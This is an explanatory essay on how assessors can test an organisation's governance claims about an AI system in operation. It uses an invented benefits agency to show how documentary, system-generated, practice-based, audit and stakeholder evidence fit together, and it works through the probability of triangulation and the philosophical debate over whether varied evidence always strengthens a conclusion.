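# Combining Documentary, System-Generated, Practice-Based, Audit and Stakeholder Evidence to Assess an AI System in Operation

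## What is assessed, and the five kinds of evidence

Organisations that use AI make statements about how they control it. A bank may state that only trained staff can change a model's settings, and a hospital may state that a doctor signs off each diagnosis. Assessing an AI system in operation means finding out whether such statements hold in daily work. The assessor can use five kinds of evidence: documents, software records, the working practice of staff, the findings of other assessors, and the accounts of people the system affects. Because any of these can mislead, the assessor can check a statement against several kinds of evidence whose likely errors differ, which is called *triangulation*.

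A *governance claim* is an organisation's statement about how it controls its AI system. A *control* is a measure that should prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as human review or access limits. An *AI use case* is one AI system that one organisation uses for one purpose, together with the people and procedures around it.

### Why the use case and not the model

Governance claims are mostly about things outside the model, such as whether anyone reads its output before acting on it. Laboratory measurements of the model's accuracy, however precise, do not show this.

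*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two imaginary hospitals that run the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, which allows a comparison with the care patients had before. It logs the cases in which a clinician overrides the model, monitors whether the model's stated confidence still matches how often it is right, and keeps records that an outsider could check. Hospital B let clinicians use the model where they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. In the paper's notation, an organisation should take a decision D only when Conf(D | E), its confidence in that decision given the evidence E, exceeds a threshold τ(D). The organisation sets the threshold beforehand, and sets it higher where mistakes would hurt people. The hospitals have the same outcomes, but only Hospital A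 has the evidence to defend its decision to deploy the model.

This is a thought experiment, and it establishes less than it may seem to: Hospital B could be just as safe as Hospital A, or safer. But everything that separates the two lies in the deployment, and an assessor who examined only the model would have to give them the same verdict. (Srivastava and Sah deliberately attach confidence to decisions and treat claims about safety or fairness as a step on the way. An assessor of governance claims works on that earlier step. Whether the claim is true comes first, and what to do about it is a matter for whoever receives the findings.)

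The US government also treats the use case as the unit of assessment. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), from the White House budget office, cites the Advancing American AI Act as a basis for the yearly inventory that federal agencies must make of their AI use cases. The current memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, keeps the inventory and adds minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. Whether AI is high-impact depends on how it is used. According to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*, the main test is whether the output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety.

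OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify their uses of AI in ordinary commercial software on a form instead of reporting every instance, but they must report each high-impact use case individually. The same product can therefore be covered by a general certification in one office and need its own entry in another. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

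An assessor still has to decide where a use case stops. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on auditing the AI features inside phone and computer operating systems, recommends starting from one concrete workflow and mapping what feeds into it: data sources, permissions, updates and fallback paths. A clean test result means little if nobody knows which of those paths the test covered. The vendor's model belongs inside the boundary too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside suppliers can update a model without the system's owner having any say, so a finding about a use case applies only to the versions and period assessed.

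### Who does the assessing

Internal auditors work for the organisation and usually have the most access to evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what such auditors would want to examine at the largest AI developers, including unredacted minutes of the board and the risk committee, which few outsiders see.

Regulators are external assessors with legal powers. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has an index of documents for organisations to supply before an AI audit. The index covers policies and change logs, as well as internal audit reports and completed external certifications.

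Public audit offices examine government bodies. In the United States, the main one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose rulebook is known as the Yellow Book. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (2024) lists the Yellow Book's users as GAO staff, other federal, state and local auditors, inspectors general, and the auditors of bodies that receive government awards.

Hired assurers are firms that give an opinion for a fee. Their rules for AI are still unsettled. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for financial auditors worldwide, proposed AI and cybersecurity assurance in 2026 as a new matter to monitor, which is some way short of setting a standard.

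Several of these people may assess the same system in turn. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested an impact assessment at the design stage, an internal audit at testing and a third-party audit at deployment, in a comment quoted in NTIA's *AI System Documentation*. An assessor who starts once the system is running may therefore already have findings from several earlier assessments.

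### The benefits agency and its claim

The example here is an invented benefits agency that decides applications for a housing allowance. A model licensed from a vendor reads each application and recommends approval or denial. Recommended denials go into a queue, where a caseworker can confirm or overturn them, and a letter then goes to the applicant. The agency states on its website that "a caseworker reviews every recommended denial".

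Lee and colleagues, who write in the tradition of safety engineering, take a claim to be a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The agency's sentence is not quite there yet. "Reviews" could mean reading the whole file or pressing a button, and "every" has no dates attached. It becomes testable when the assessor splits it into four parts:

1. A rule exists. Some document with authority obliges a caseworker to review each recommended denial before the letter goes out.
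2. The workflow enforces the rule. The case system holds a recommended denial until a caseworker has dealt with it, and there is no way around the queue.
3. People follow the rule. Over the period in question, caseworkers did examine the cases.
4. The review catches errors. When the model wrongly recommends a denial, caseworkers overturn it often enough to matter.

Each part can hold while the next one fails. The agency might have a good policy that its case system doesn't enforce, or the system might require a click that caseworkers make in three seconds. Caseworkers might read every file carefully and still miss the model's mistakes because the screen omits the payslip that would have revealed them. A later part can also hold when an earlier one fails. For example, caseworkers may review every denial out of habit, without a written rule.

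*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* has a scoring scale with much the same steps. A control that exists only as a policy statement scores at most 1 out of 3, and one configured for the specific feature can score 2. A score of 3 requires enforcement, with protected records and tests that try to break the control. A score of 0 requires positive evidence that the control is absent or contradicted. The scale stops at enforcement, but the agency's claim also needs the fourth part, because a review that never changes an outcome does not help a wrongly refused applicant.

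Auditors distinguish two kinds of effectiveness, which together cover the four parts. *Design effectiveness* is whether a control would work if people carried it out as described. Parts one and two supply the description, and an assessor can sometimes reject the design before opening any cases. The screen without the payslip, for example, fails at this stage, however diligent the caseworkers are. *Operating effectiveness* is whether people carried out the control over a period and whether it worked, which covers parts three and four. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for managers in federal agencies, adds a step between design and operation, implementing the control, which roughly corresponds to part two of the agency's claim.

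To test operation, financial auditors first write down what would count as performing the control and what would count as departing from it. This method comes from ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, cited here in its Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). At the agency, performance might be a caseworker opening the applicant's file before confirming a denial. Sending the denial letter before anyone had opened the file would be a departure. Part four can borrow a test from *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. To find out whether a developer's safety framework has any effect, the auditor looks for documented occasions on which it stopped or materially changed a decision. At the agency, the auditor would look for recommended denials that caseworkers overturned. Finding none over a year would need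 explaining, unless the model were extraordinarily good.

### Five kinds, by what each is a record of

| Kind of evidence | What it is a record of | Example from the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | What people laid down as a rule or decided, in texts they wrote | The review policy; the approval of the system |
| System-generated | Events and settings, as software registered them while it ran | The time at which a caseworker opened a file |
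| Practice-based | How staff work, as the assessor watched, asked about or tested it | An afternoon beside a caseworker |
| Audit | What another assessor found | A past report by the agency's internal auditors |
| Stakeholder | What the system did, as affected people or those who speak for them report it | A refused applicant's letter of appeal |

Practice-based evidence includes *re-performance*, in which the assessor repeats a control or decision independently and compares the results. At the agency, the assessor would review a batch of past denials afresh and check how often the caseworkers had reached the same answer.

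Here, "audit evidence" means only the findings of other assessors, as in the fourth row of the table. ISA 500 uses the term more broadly, for all the information an auditor uses in reaching a conclusion, which would cover every row. The IAASB is revising that definition. Under its August 2026 draft, information becomes audit evidence only once the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standards board.

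Some material does not fit neatly into one row. Its classification usually depends on who or what made the statement, regardless of where it is now stored. An audit log, despite its name, is system-generated evidence, because software wrote it and it contains no assessor's findings. A complaints database can contain several kinds of evidence. The applicant's own words are stakeholder evidence, while the time of receipt recorded by the software is system-generated. If a member of staff later typed "resolved, no error", that note is documentary evidence, because someone wrote it to record a decision.

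One person can also give two kinds of evidence in the same interview. A caseworker who explains to the assessor how reviews go on a busy Monday is giving practice-based evidence. If the same caseworker then complains that the queue makes honest review impossible and that staff are blamed when an appeal succeeds, that is stakeholder evidence, because the caseworker is speaking as someone the system affects. The classification also depends on who the assessor is. An internal audit report is audit evidence for a regulator, but the internal auditors who wrote it cannot use it as evidence for the conclusions it contains.

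A newer difficulty arises when a language model drafts the written reason for a decision and a caseworker signs it. The draft is software output. The signature shows that the caseworker adopted the text, but only the caseworker's changes give much evidence that a person thought about the case.

Sorting the evidence matters because each kind is unreliable in a different way, and because an assessor who files one complaint under two headings will count it as two pieces of support.

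### The older division into three

The five kinds are a working classification with no official standing, and neither ISA 500 nor the Yellow Book uses it. Others sort the same material differently. Lee and colleagues divide evidence for AI safety arguments into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. These are mostly ways of showing how a system behaves, and the agency's logs and its applicants' complaints would probably both count as operational or field data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* labels evidence by what it is about, so logs of where training data came from count as "procedural" and security logs as "technical".

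The best-established alternative classification is the Yellow Book's, in GAO's *Requirements* for evidence. Physical evidence is what auditors inspect or observe directly. Documentary evidence is information that already exists, and testimonial evidence is what people tell auditors in interviews, focus groups or questionnaires. GAO classifies evidence by its form and how the auditor collected it, whereas the five kinds classify it by origin. For GAO, the agency's review policy and an extract from its case database are both documentary. That is awkward when the claim is about an AI system, because the policy records what managers wanted, the extract records what software registered, and the whole assessment may depend on the difference. An applicant's complaint would be documentary in a letter but testimonial in an interview.

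The older division separates two kinds of evidence that the list of five groups together as practice-based. GAO classes watching a caseworker review a file as physical evidence, and hearing the caseworker describe the review as testimonial evidence. The difference matters because GAO and ISA 500 both generally rate what an auditor observes directly above what the auditor learns second-hand. An assessor who uses the five kinds should therefore also note whether each piece of practice-based evidence came from observation or from someone's account.

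### Sufficient, relevant, reliable

Evidence of any kind has to pass some tests before it can support a finding. One is *relevance*, its logical connection to the point at issue. Here, relevance is judged mainly against the four parts of the agency's claim. A signed, authentic policy, for example, is relevant to part one but has almost no bearing on part three.

Relevance also depends on the direction of the test. In an example from ISA 500, an auditor who suspects that a company has left debts out of its accounts won't find them by checking the recorded debts, and has to look at later payments and unpaid invoices. The agency's claim about "every" denial needs the same kind of test. If the assessor samples the log of completed reviews, each one may have a caseworker's name on it, but a denial that skipped review would not be in the log. The assessor has to start with the denial letters and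 trace them back to the log.

*Reliability* is how far the assessor can trust the information, given its source, its nature and how the assessor obtained it. GAO uses the word more narrowly, for consistency when someone measures or tests the information again, and has a separate test of *validity*, which is whether the evidence represents what it purports to represent. ISA 500 has no separate test of that name. The distinction is useful for AI systems because a field marked "reviewed: yes" may come out the same every time the assessor extracts it, yet show only that someone clicked a button.

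ISA 500 offers some rules of thumb, all subject to exceptions. Evidence from independent outside sources is more reliable than internal evidence, originals are better than copies, and documents are better than speech. The standard illustrates the last rule by comparing a record made during a meeting with someone's later recollection of it. The agency's policy is not a record of any review, so on part three it does not outweigh a caseworker's admission that nobody reads the files. The August 2026 draft would replace some of this ranking with more detailed questions about accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The Australian board stresses that these are not a checklist and that auditors would have to choose the ones that matter in the circumstances.

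*Sufficiency* is about the quantity of evidence. How much is enough depends on the risk of a wrong conclusion and the quality of the evidence the assessor already has. Under GAO's standard, evidence is sufficient if it would persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Volume does not make up for poor quality, so ten thousand rows of "reviewed: yes" are no better than ten if the field records only clicks. Asking people is ordinarily not enough to show operating effectiveness either. Under ISA 500, the assessor would still need other evidence even if every caseworker at the agency said they read each file.

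*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* uses a scale on which a gap in the evidence leaves a control undetermined rather than proving it absent. Under ISA 500, however, management's refusal to supply a statement the auditor has requested can itself be evidence. An assessor can apply both principles. If the invented agency never kept review logs for March, the assessor knows little about that month's reviews, but if the agency has the logs and refuses to hand them over, the assessor records the refusal as evidence.

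## Why agreement between different kinds of evidence counts for more

If the benefits agency's managers give the assessor five copies of the review policy, the last four add nothing. The assessor learns much more when the policy, the case system's log and a caseworker's account all indicate the same practice. The copies would match whether or not anyone reviewed the denials, but evidence with separate origins probably wouldn't agree if no one had. This basic argument for triangulation is mostly right, but it depends on conditions that real evidence often fails to meet, and philosophers have found cases in which more varied evidence supports a claim less.

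### Origins of the idea

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying, where bearings from two different places fix the position of a landmark. Social scientists had the idea before they borrowed the word. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, wrote that validation "is typically convergent", meaning that psychologists confirm a measurement by reaching the same result through an independent procedure. They worried that a test score reflects the method of testing as well as the trait being measured.

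Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of methods. Suppose the traits are diligence and honesty. If parents and teachers agree about which children are diligent, the ratings converge. But if each teacher gives a child nearly the same mark for both traits, the marks may show little more than how much the teacher likes the child. Campbell and Fiske therefore also wanted measurements of different traits not to correlate too strongly, which they called discriminant validity.

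Eugene Webb, Campbell and their colleagues introduced the term "triangulation" to social research in 1966. In 1970 the sociologist Norman Denzin distinguished four types, in which researchers vary their data, investigators, theories or methods. At the agency, an assessor could vary the data by interviewing caseworkers in two offices, the investigator by having a second assessor repeat the interviews, and the method by checking the interviews against the log.

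*Why Triangulate?* (Mathison, 1988) traces this history and objects to the expectation that different sources will lead to a single conclusion. They can produce three outcomes. At the agency, evidence would be *convergent* if the log showed caseworkers opening each file and the caseworkers described doing so. It would be *inconsistent* if the log showed files open for ten minutes while caseworkers spoke of skimming them, since the two accounts might or might not fit together. It would be *contradictory* if the log put a review at 10:02 and the applicant had a denial email from 9:40. Mathison argues that the researcher, not the method, has to make sense of whichever outcome occurs.

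### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that agreement supports a claim has three premises:

1. Each source is better than chance. It supports the claim more often when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. The sources' errors have different causes.
3. The sources bear on the same claim.

If all three hold, several sources can agree on a false claim only through unrelated mistakes that happen to point the same way.

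An assessor can use probability theory to measure how much agreement strengthens the support for a claim. Suppose a source reports "true" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The *likelihood ratio* of a "true" report is then 0.8/0.2 = 4. When the source reports "true", the assessor multiplies the odds on the claim by 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

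*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) sets out when an assessor can multiply the ratios of several sources. The reports must be independent given the truth of the claim, meaning that if someone already knew whether the claim was true, hearing one report would not change the probability of the next. Without that knowledge, one report does make the next more likely, because both depend on the same facts. If five such sources agree and each has a ratio of 4, the assessor multiplies even odds by 4 five times and gets 1,024 to 1.

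Now suppose that the first source reports "true", and that each of the other four copies it with probability 0.5 and otherwise judges independently. If the claim is true, each later source also reports "true" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each later source therefore multiplies the ratio by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the total is 4 × 1.5⁴, or about 20 to 1.

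| Chance that each later source copied the first | Ratio each later source adds | Odds after five agreeing sources | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.93 | 294 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 5 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying removes about 70% of the odds. But a source that *disagrees* with the first cannot have copied it, so its report still divides the odds by 4, as an independent report would. When an assessor suspects that the agency's staff have compared notes, the one caseworker who gives a different account deserves more attention than any who agree.

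These results also depend on the starting odds. If the assessor begins at 9 to 1 against the claim, perhaps because similar agencies have mostly failed such checks, the ratio of 20 leads to odds of only a little over 2 to 1 in favour. A claim that was very improbable to begin with can remain doubtful even after strong agreement.

The 0.8 and 0.2 are made up, and nobody has measured how often caseworkers describe their own reviews correctly. Belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probabilities, let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted in cases like this. The arithmetic is useful mainly for comparisons. For example, two separate sources (16 to 1) provide nearly as much support as five sources that may well have copied.

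### Whether each source is better than chance

Independent sources add little evidence if they would support a claim almost as often when it is false as when it is true. Suppose that caseworkers who review denials tell an assessor so 99% of the time, and that those who don't still say they do 95% of the time because they fear for their jobs. Each such answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, and five independent answers have a combined ratio of about 1.2.

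Stegenga (2009) argues similarly in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that several mediocre experiments may give no better reason to believe a scientific hypothesis than one does. This seems too strong as a general rule, since any source with a ratio above 1 adds something. But an assessor could easily spend a week on interviews like these and gain almost no evidence.

It helps to ask whether each piece of evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. For example, a review log with no way to record a skipped review would look the same whether or not reviews were skipped.

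The assessor can also apply Campbell and Fiske's requirement of divergence by asking staff about a control already known to have failed, such as a monthly report that the agency stopped producing in spring. If they describe that control as working well too, their praise of the denial review deserves little weight.

### Whether the errors have different causes

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They had seen it with both electron and light microscopes, in bacteria preserved in several ways, and went on to purify it and investigate its function. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artefact. According to Stegenga and Menon, the varied observations shared a technique for preparing the samples, so a flaw in that technique could make them all wrong.

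An assessor who discovers a bottleneck of this kind should withdraw the extra support that came from agreement, without concluding that the agency's claim is false. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues argued that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. They had six lines of evidence, including chemical analysis, molecular weight and the effects of enzymes. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might contain traces of protein, and that the chemical tests of the day could miss protein making up as much as 5% of the sample. The hypothesis was right, even though this was a fair objection to the evidence.

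Not every shared assumption is a problem. Two kinds of microscope may both depend on the theory of light waves, but Stegenga and Menon point out that a sufficiently well-established theory can be left out of the calculation. At the agency, the log and the letter system might both take the time from one server clock. If the assessor has checked the clock, this shared dependence does little harm. An unchecked "reviewed" field that feeds both a dashboard and a monthly report is much more worrying.

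Stegenga and Menon also show that separate methods are not enough. In an invented murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each feature. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The clues interact even though hair and blood tests are quite different techniques.

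Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common, but one could arise at the agency. Suppose one log entry shows that a caseworker had an application open from 10:00 to 10:20, which looks like a careful reading, and another shows that the same caseworker had a second application open over the same 20 minutes. Each entry alone supports the claim that someone read the file, but together they suggest that the caseworker opened files in bulk and left them on the screen.

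### Common sources in the assessment of AI

A *common source* is an origin that two pieces of evidence share, so that one error can corrupt both. Different kinds of evidence can easily have a common source. If the agency's software fills in the "reviewed" field whenever a case closes, the log will show that every case was reviewed. The managers' monthly report will repeat the figure, and so will an internal audit that relied on the report. The system-generated, documentary and audit evidence will then agree because it all depends on one badly designed field. Conversely, two complaints from applicants who have never heard of each other are the same kind of evidence but may be almost independent.

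People can also be a common source. In the invented case, the assessor's first week produces five items supporting part three of the claim, that caseworkers examine the cases: interviews with a team leader and two caseworkers, an entry in the agency's AI register, and a quality summary. All five include the statement that staff "check the income evidence before confirming". The case screen has no "income evidence" field and labels the document "proof of earnings". When the assessor asks one caseworker about the phrase, the caseworker forwards a briefing sheet that the compliance team sent to every interviewee the day before. The same team wrote the register entry and the quality summary.

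The assessor had what looked like evidence worth 1,024 to 1. If everyone was repeating the compliance team, it is worth 4 to 1 at best, and that assumes the team would have been less likely to write the sheet had the claim been false. It may well have written the same sheet either way, in which case the five items are worth next to nothing. (There needn't be anything sinister about this. Nervous staff often want to know what an assessor will ask.)

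The odd phrase exposed the briefing. A shared mistake or peculiarity suggests that two sources are connected, because independent witnesses would be unlikely to produce the same one. Agreement on a true fact doesn't show a connection, since the fact itself would explain the agreement.

Compliance teams can give separate documents a common source, and AI tools do this with less effort. An organisation might have one language model draft its risk assessment, its register entry, the minutes of its oversight meetings and the written reasons for each decision. If the model's instructions include the sentence "a caseworker reviews every recommended denial", all these documents may repeat the claim in different words and under different people's signatures. The varied wording makes the common source harder to spot than if the same paragraph had been pasted into each document.

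Universities face much the same problem with coursework. Shakiba (2026), in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?*, describes a postgraduate engineering course at the University of Sydney with 87 students in 17 teams, who could delegate much of their work to AI. Since good code no longer showed that a student understood it, the course collected six types of evidence:

- the product itself
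- the history of how it developed, including a journal of AI use
- tests
- explanations
- written reflections
- individual work, such as quizzes and a supervised exam

Shakiba concluded that six types of evidence "do not necessarily provide six independent sources of assurance", because a student could use AI for the code, the journal, the reflection and the prepared explanation. Shakiba proposed including evidence that the same AI-assisted workflow cannot produce. The supervised written exam, where students could not use AI, provided such evidence and counted for 30% of the mark.

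Another of Shakiba's lessons is that collecting several types of evidence doesn't mean anyone compares them. Staff followed up when something looked wrong, but they had no systematic procedure and too little time. The demonstrations were also weaker evidence than planned. Every team member was supposed to be able to explain any part of the system, but two minutes of questions usually left time for only one or two students to answer.

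The parallel with an organisation is fairly close, although the paper reports on one course without a comparison group, and Shakiba did not measure how strongly the types of evidence were correlated. An assessor's nearest equivalent to the supervised exam is a task the organisation could not prepare for, such as asking a caseworker to work through an unfamiliar file while the assessor watches. Records from before the organisation knew of the assessment are also useful because later briefings cannot have influenced them, unless someone altered the records.

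The assessor can also introduce a shared source of error. If one language model summarises the interviews, the log and the complaints, its flaws can affect all three, much as every sample that showed mesosomes had gone through the same preparation. A model that tends to smooth over awkward details could produce summaries that agree when the originals didn't. Reading a sample of the originals takes little effort and helps guard against this.

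Stegenga, citing the philosopher William Bechtel, notes that researchers often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, so later agreement between the two is partly a product of the calibration. Similarly, if an agency adjusted its monitoring dashboard until the totals matched its managers' returns, their agreement would partly reflect that adjustment.

No test can prove that two sources are independent. Stegenga and Menon consider the conditions for multiplying ratios hard to verify in practice, even for laboratory experimenters. But an assessor can trace each item back to whoever or whatever first produced it, count the origins instead of the items, and ask what single failure would make all the items wrong.

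### Whether the sources bear on the same claim

People use triangulation either to check the same fact against two sources, which Breitmayer and colleagues call *confirmation*, or to cover different parts of a larger subject, which they call *completeness*. They complain that many researchers who report triangulating do not show that it contributed to either.

In surveying, bearings can both add information and check one another. One bearing places a landmark somewhere along a line, and a second fixes its position where the two lines cross. Each supplies information the other lacks, but neither checks the other. Only a third bearing can reveal an error, if its line misses that point.

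The likelihood ratios multiply only for confirmation, where several pieces of evidence support the same part of a claim. Suppose an assessor has one piece of evidence for each of the four parts of the agency's claim: a policy for the rule, a system setting for its enforcement, an observed afternoon for actual practice, and a re-performance exercise for whether the review catches errors. Each piece has a ratio of 4. Multiplying them to get odds of 256 to 1 would be a mistake, because each concerns a different part. Starting from even odds, each part has a probability of 80%, and the complete claim needs all four. If the parts were unrelated, its probability would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. An agency that does one part well will often do the others well too, so the real figure is probably higher, but it cannot exceed 80%.

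An assessor with a policy, a log, an interview and a complaint may still have only one source for each point. Treating this variety as corroboration is probably the easiest mistake to make with a varied file of evidence. The assessor does need evidence on every point, since confirming one point five times would leave the others unexamined. But for a point that matters and is in doubt, the assessor needs at least two sources that bear on it.

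Even then, it can be unclear whether two sources bear on the same thing. Stegenga calls this problem *incongruity*. Results from different methods are in something like different languages, so comparing them requires further assumptions, and the agreement is weak if those assumptions are weak. For example, "the file was open for four minutes" supports "the caseworker examined the case" only if four minutes is long enough and the caseworker was looking at the screen.

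### Cases in which varied evidence supports less

Other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Philosophers call this general principle the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that it can fail.

In their model, an instrument tests a consequence of the hypothesis, but nobody knows whether the instrument works. A working instrument always reports correctly, while a broken one gives a positive report at random with a fixed probability. In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, the instrument has a 0.2 chance of working, and a broken instrument gives a positive report with probability 0.2. The consequence holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false.

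One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.65. A second raises it to 0.80 if it comes from the same instrument, but to only 0.77 if it comes from a different, independent one. This is because a broken instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so repetition suggests that the instrument works. Here, the probability that it works rises from 0.2 to 0.76 when one instrument gives both reports, but to only 0.46 for each instrument when the reports come from two. Bovens and Hartmann show that two positive reports from a single instrument support the hypothesis more whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is more than a half, where *r* is the chance that the instrument works and *a* is the chance that a broken one gives a positive report.

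Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replied that unreliable sources rarely report at random. An economist who computes a misleading correlation and reruns the same command will get the same misleading number. If an unreliable source is biased in a fixed direction, as Claveau assumes, repeating its report adds nothing, and fully independent sources always give stronger support than fully dependent ones. In the example above, the figure for a single instrument stays at 0.65 however often it repeats its report, while two independent instruments still reach 0.77.

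Claveau's picture fits governance claims better, I would say of most sources an assessor meets, were it not for the occasional careless clerk.

Repeating the same check helps mainly when the likely error is random, such as a tired employee misreading a form. A caseworker who has been briefed on what to say will give the same answer each time, and a field that is filled in automatically will be filled in every time.

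Claveau did find an exception when independence comes in degrees, as it did for two teams of physicists who measured the speed of neutrinos with different detectors but the same particle beam. In Claveau's model, a little more independence can sometimes weaken the support, though only when the sources have less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that this exception comes from an inconsistent way of measuring independence and disappears under a simpler one. Landes does not regard the thesis as vindicated, because it still fails in other models, including one by Osimani and Landes.

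Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis can fail even without untrustworthy sources. In their account, evidence can vary in why its sources might be unreliable and in which consequences of the hypothesis it tests. Fully independent sources are always better than fully dependent ones, but testing a different consequence does not always help. In one example, two independent sources each have a 50% chance of being reliable. If both report the same consequence, the probability of the hypothesis reaches 0.85, but if they report different consequences, it reaches only 0.79.

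Some signs seldom appear even when the hypothesis is true, but almost never appear when it is false. If an assessor hears of one, confirming by a separate route that it is real can be worth more than hearing of a second, different sign of this kind. At the agency, such a sign might be a caseworker's note questioning the model's reasoning. Most genuine reviews would leave no such note, but a sham review would hardly ever produce one.

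With a single source, a second favourable report can even reduce confidence, as when a manager answers yes to every question. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and its first report of a rare sign raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. When the same source then reports a second rare sign, the probability falls to 0.67, because bias has become the more likely explanation.

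Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". The exceptions matter less to an assessor than this may suggest, because they mostly concern whether to test something new or retest something old, and they give little reason to prefer sources that share a bias.

### The objection that varied evidence often disagrees

Stegenga's objection is more practical. Agreement between independent methods may be excellent evidence, but in difficult cases the methods usually don't agree, and there is no accepted rule for combining them when they don't.

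Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to believe that it spreads by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks rarely jumped long distances and staff seldom caught it without close contact with a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, some animal studies, and an outbreak among passengers on a grounded aircraft. The answer determined whether health workers needed expensive fitted masks or cheap surgical ones. In 2007 the UK Department of Health said the "balance of evidence" favoured droplets and contact, but didn't specify how it had weighed the evidence. Stegenga argues that in such cases having many kinds of evidence is "worse than useless", because the variety causes the problem.

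One could answer that disagreement is no objection to robustness, the philosophers' word for this kind of agreement, because robustness means agreement by definition. Stegenga accepts the definition but replies that it gives the assessor no guidance when the evidence disagrees, which is when guidance is needed. Hey's *Robust and Discordant Evidence* responds with examples from clinical research to argue that robustness has an important role as an *aim* of inquiry. On this view, researchers investigate disagreement between methods and work towards agreement.

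Researchers have made some progress on rules for combining evidence. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* develops two rules for how modellers and experimenters should update their probabilities as new results come in. *Assessing Triangulation Across Methodologies, Methods, and Stakeholder Groups* (2018) describes a simpler method for evaluators, a colour-coded system for recording how far findings converge. Neither provides an agreed formula for weighing different kinds of evidence, such as a log and a complaint, against each other.

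Stegenga is right about the missing formula, but "worse than useless" goes too far, because conflicting evidence can correct unjustified confidence. An assessor with only the agency's log would feel more confident than one who also had an applicant's email from before the logged review, but the log alone doesn't justify that extra confidence. The assessor also usually knows something about which source is more likely to be wrong, and can look for the cause of the conflict before deciding how much weight to give each.

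## Policies, registers and other documentary evidence

An assessment usually starts with documents, because an organisation can send them before anyone visits. At the invented benefits agency, the assessor's first request produces the review policy and a training certificate for every caseworker, all genuine. The policy shows that a rule exists, which is part one of the agency's claim, but the certificates are weak evidence for part three, that people follow the rule.

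### What a document can establish

Some documents create the fact they record. When the agency's director signs the review policy, the rule comes into force, so the signed policy is about the best possible evidence of the rule. An approval works the same way, and shows who accepted responsibility for the system and when. But a sentence such as "caseworkers read the full file", even in the same policy, describes something that happens elsewhere, and its writer may have been mistaken or merely hopeful.

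Documents can also show what an organisation knew at a particular time. Suppose a risk assessment written before the launch lists the risk that caseworkers will confirm the model's recommendations without reading the file. Managers could not later claim that nobody had thought of this, and the assessor can ask what they did about it. The entry doesn't show that caseworkers actually skip the file. It is still more trustworthy than most entries, because its author had little reason to invent a problem.

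Other evidence cannot easily replace a record of how people made a decision. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposals for documenting AI and 21 empirical studies. Winecoff and Bogen point out that nobody can deduce from a finished system which reviews took place or what its developers did about risks, and that this history may be very hard to reconstruct later. They also found little direct evidence that documentation improves governance.

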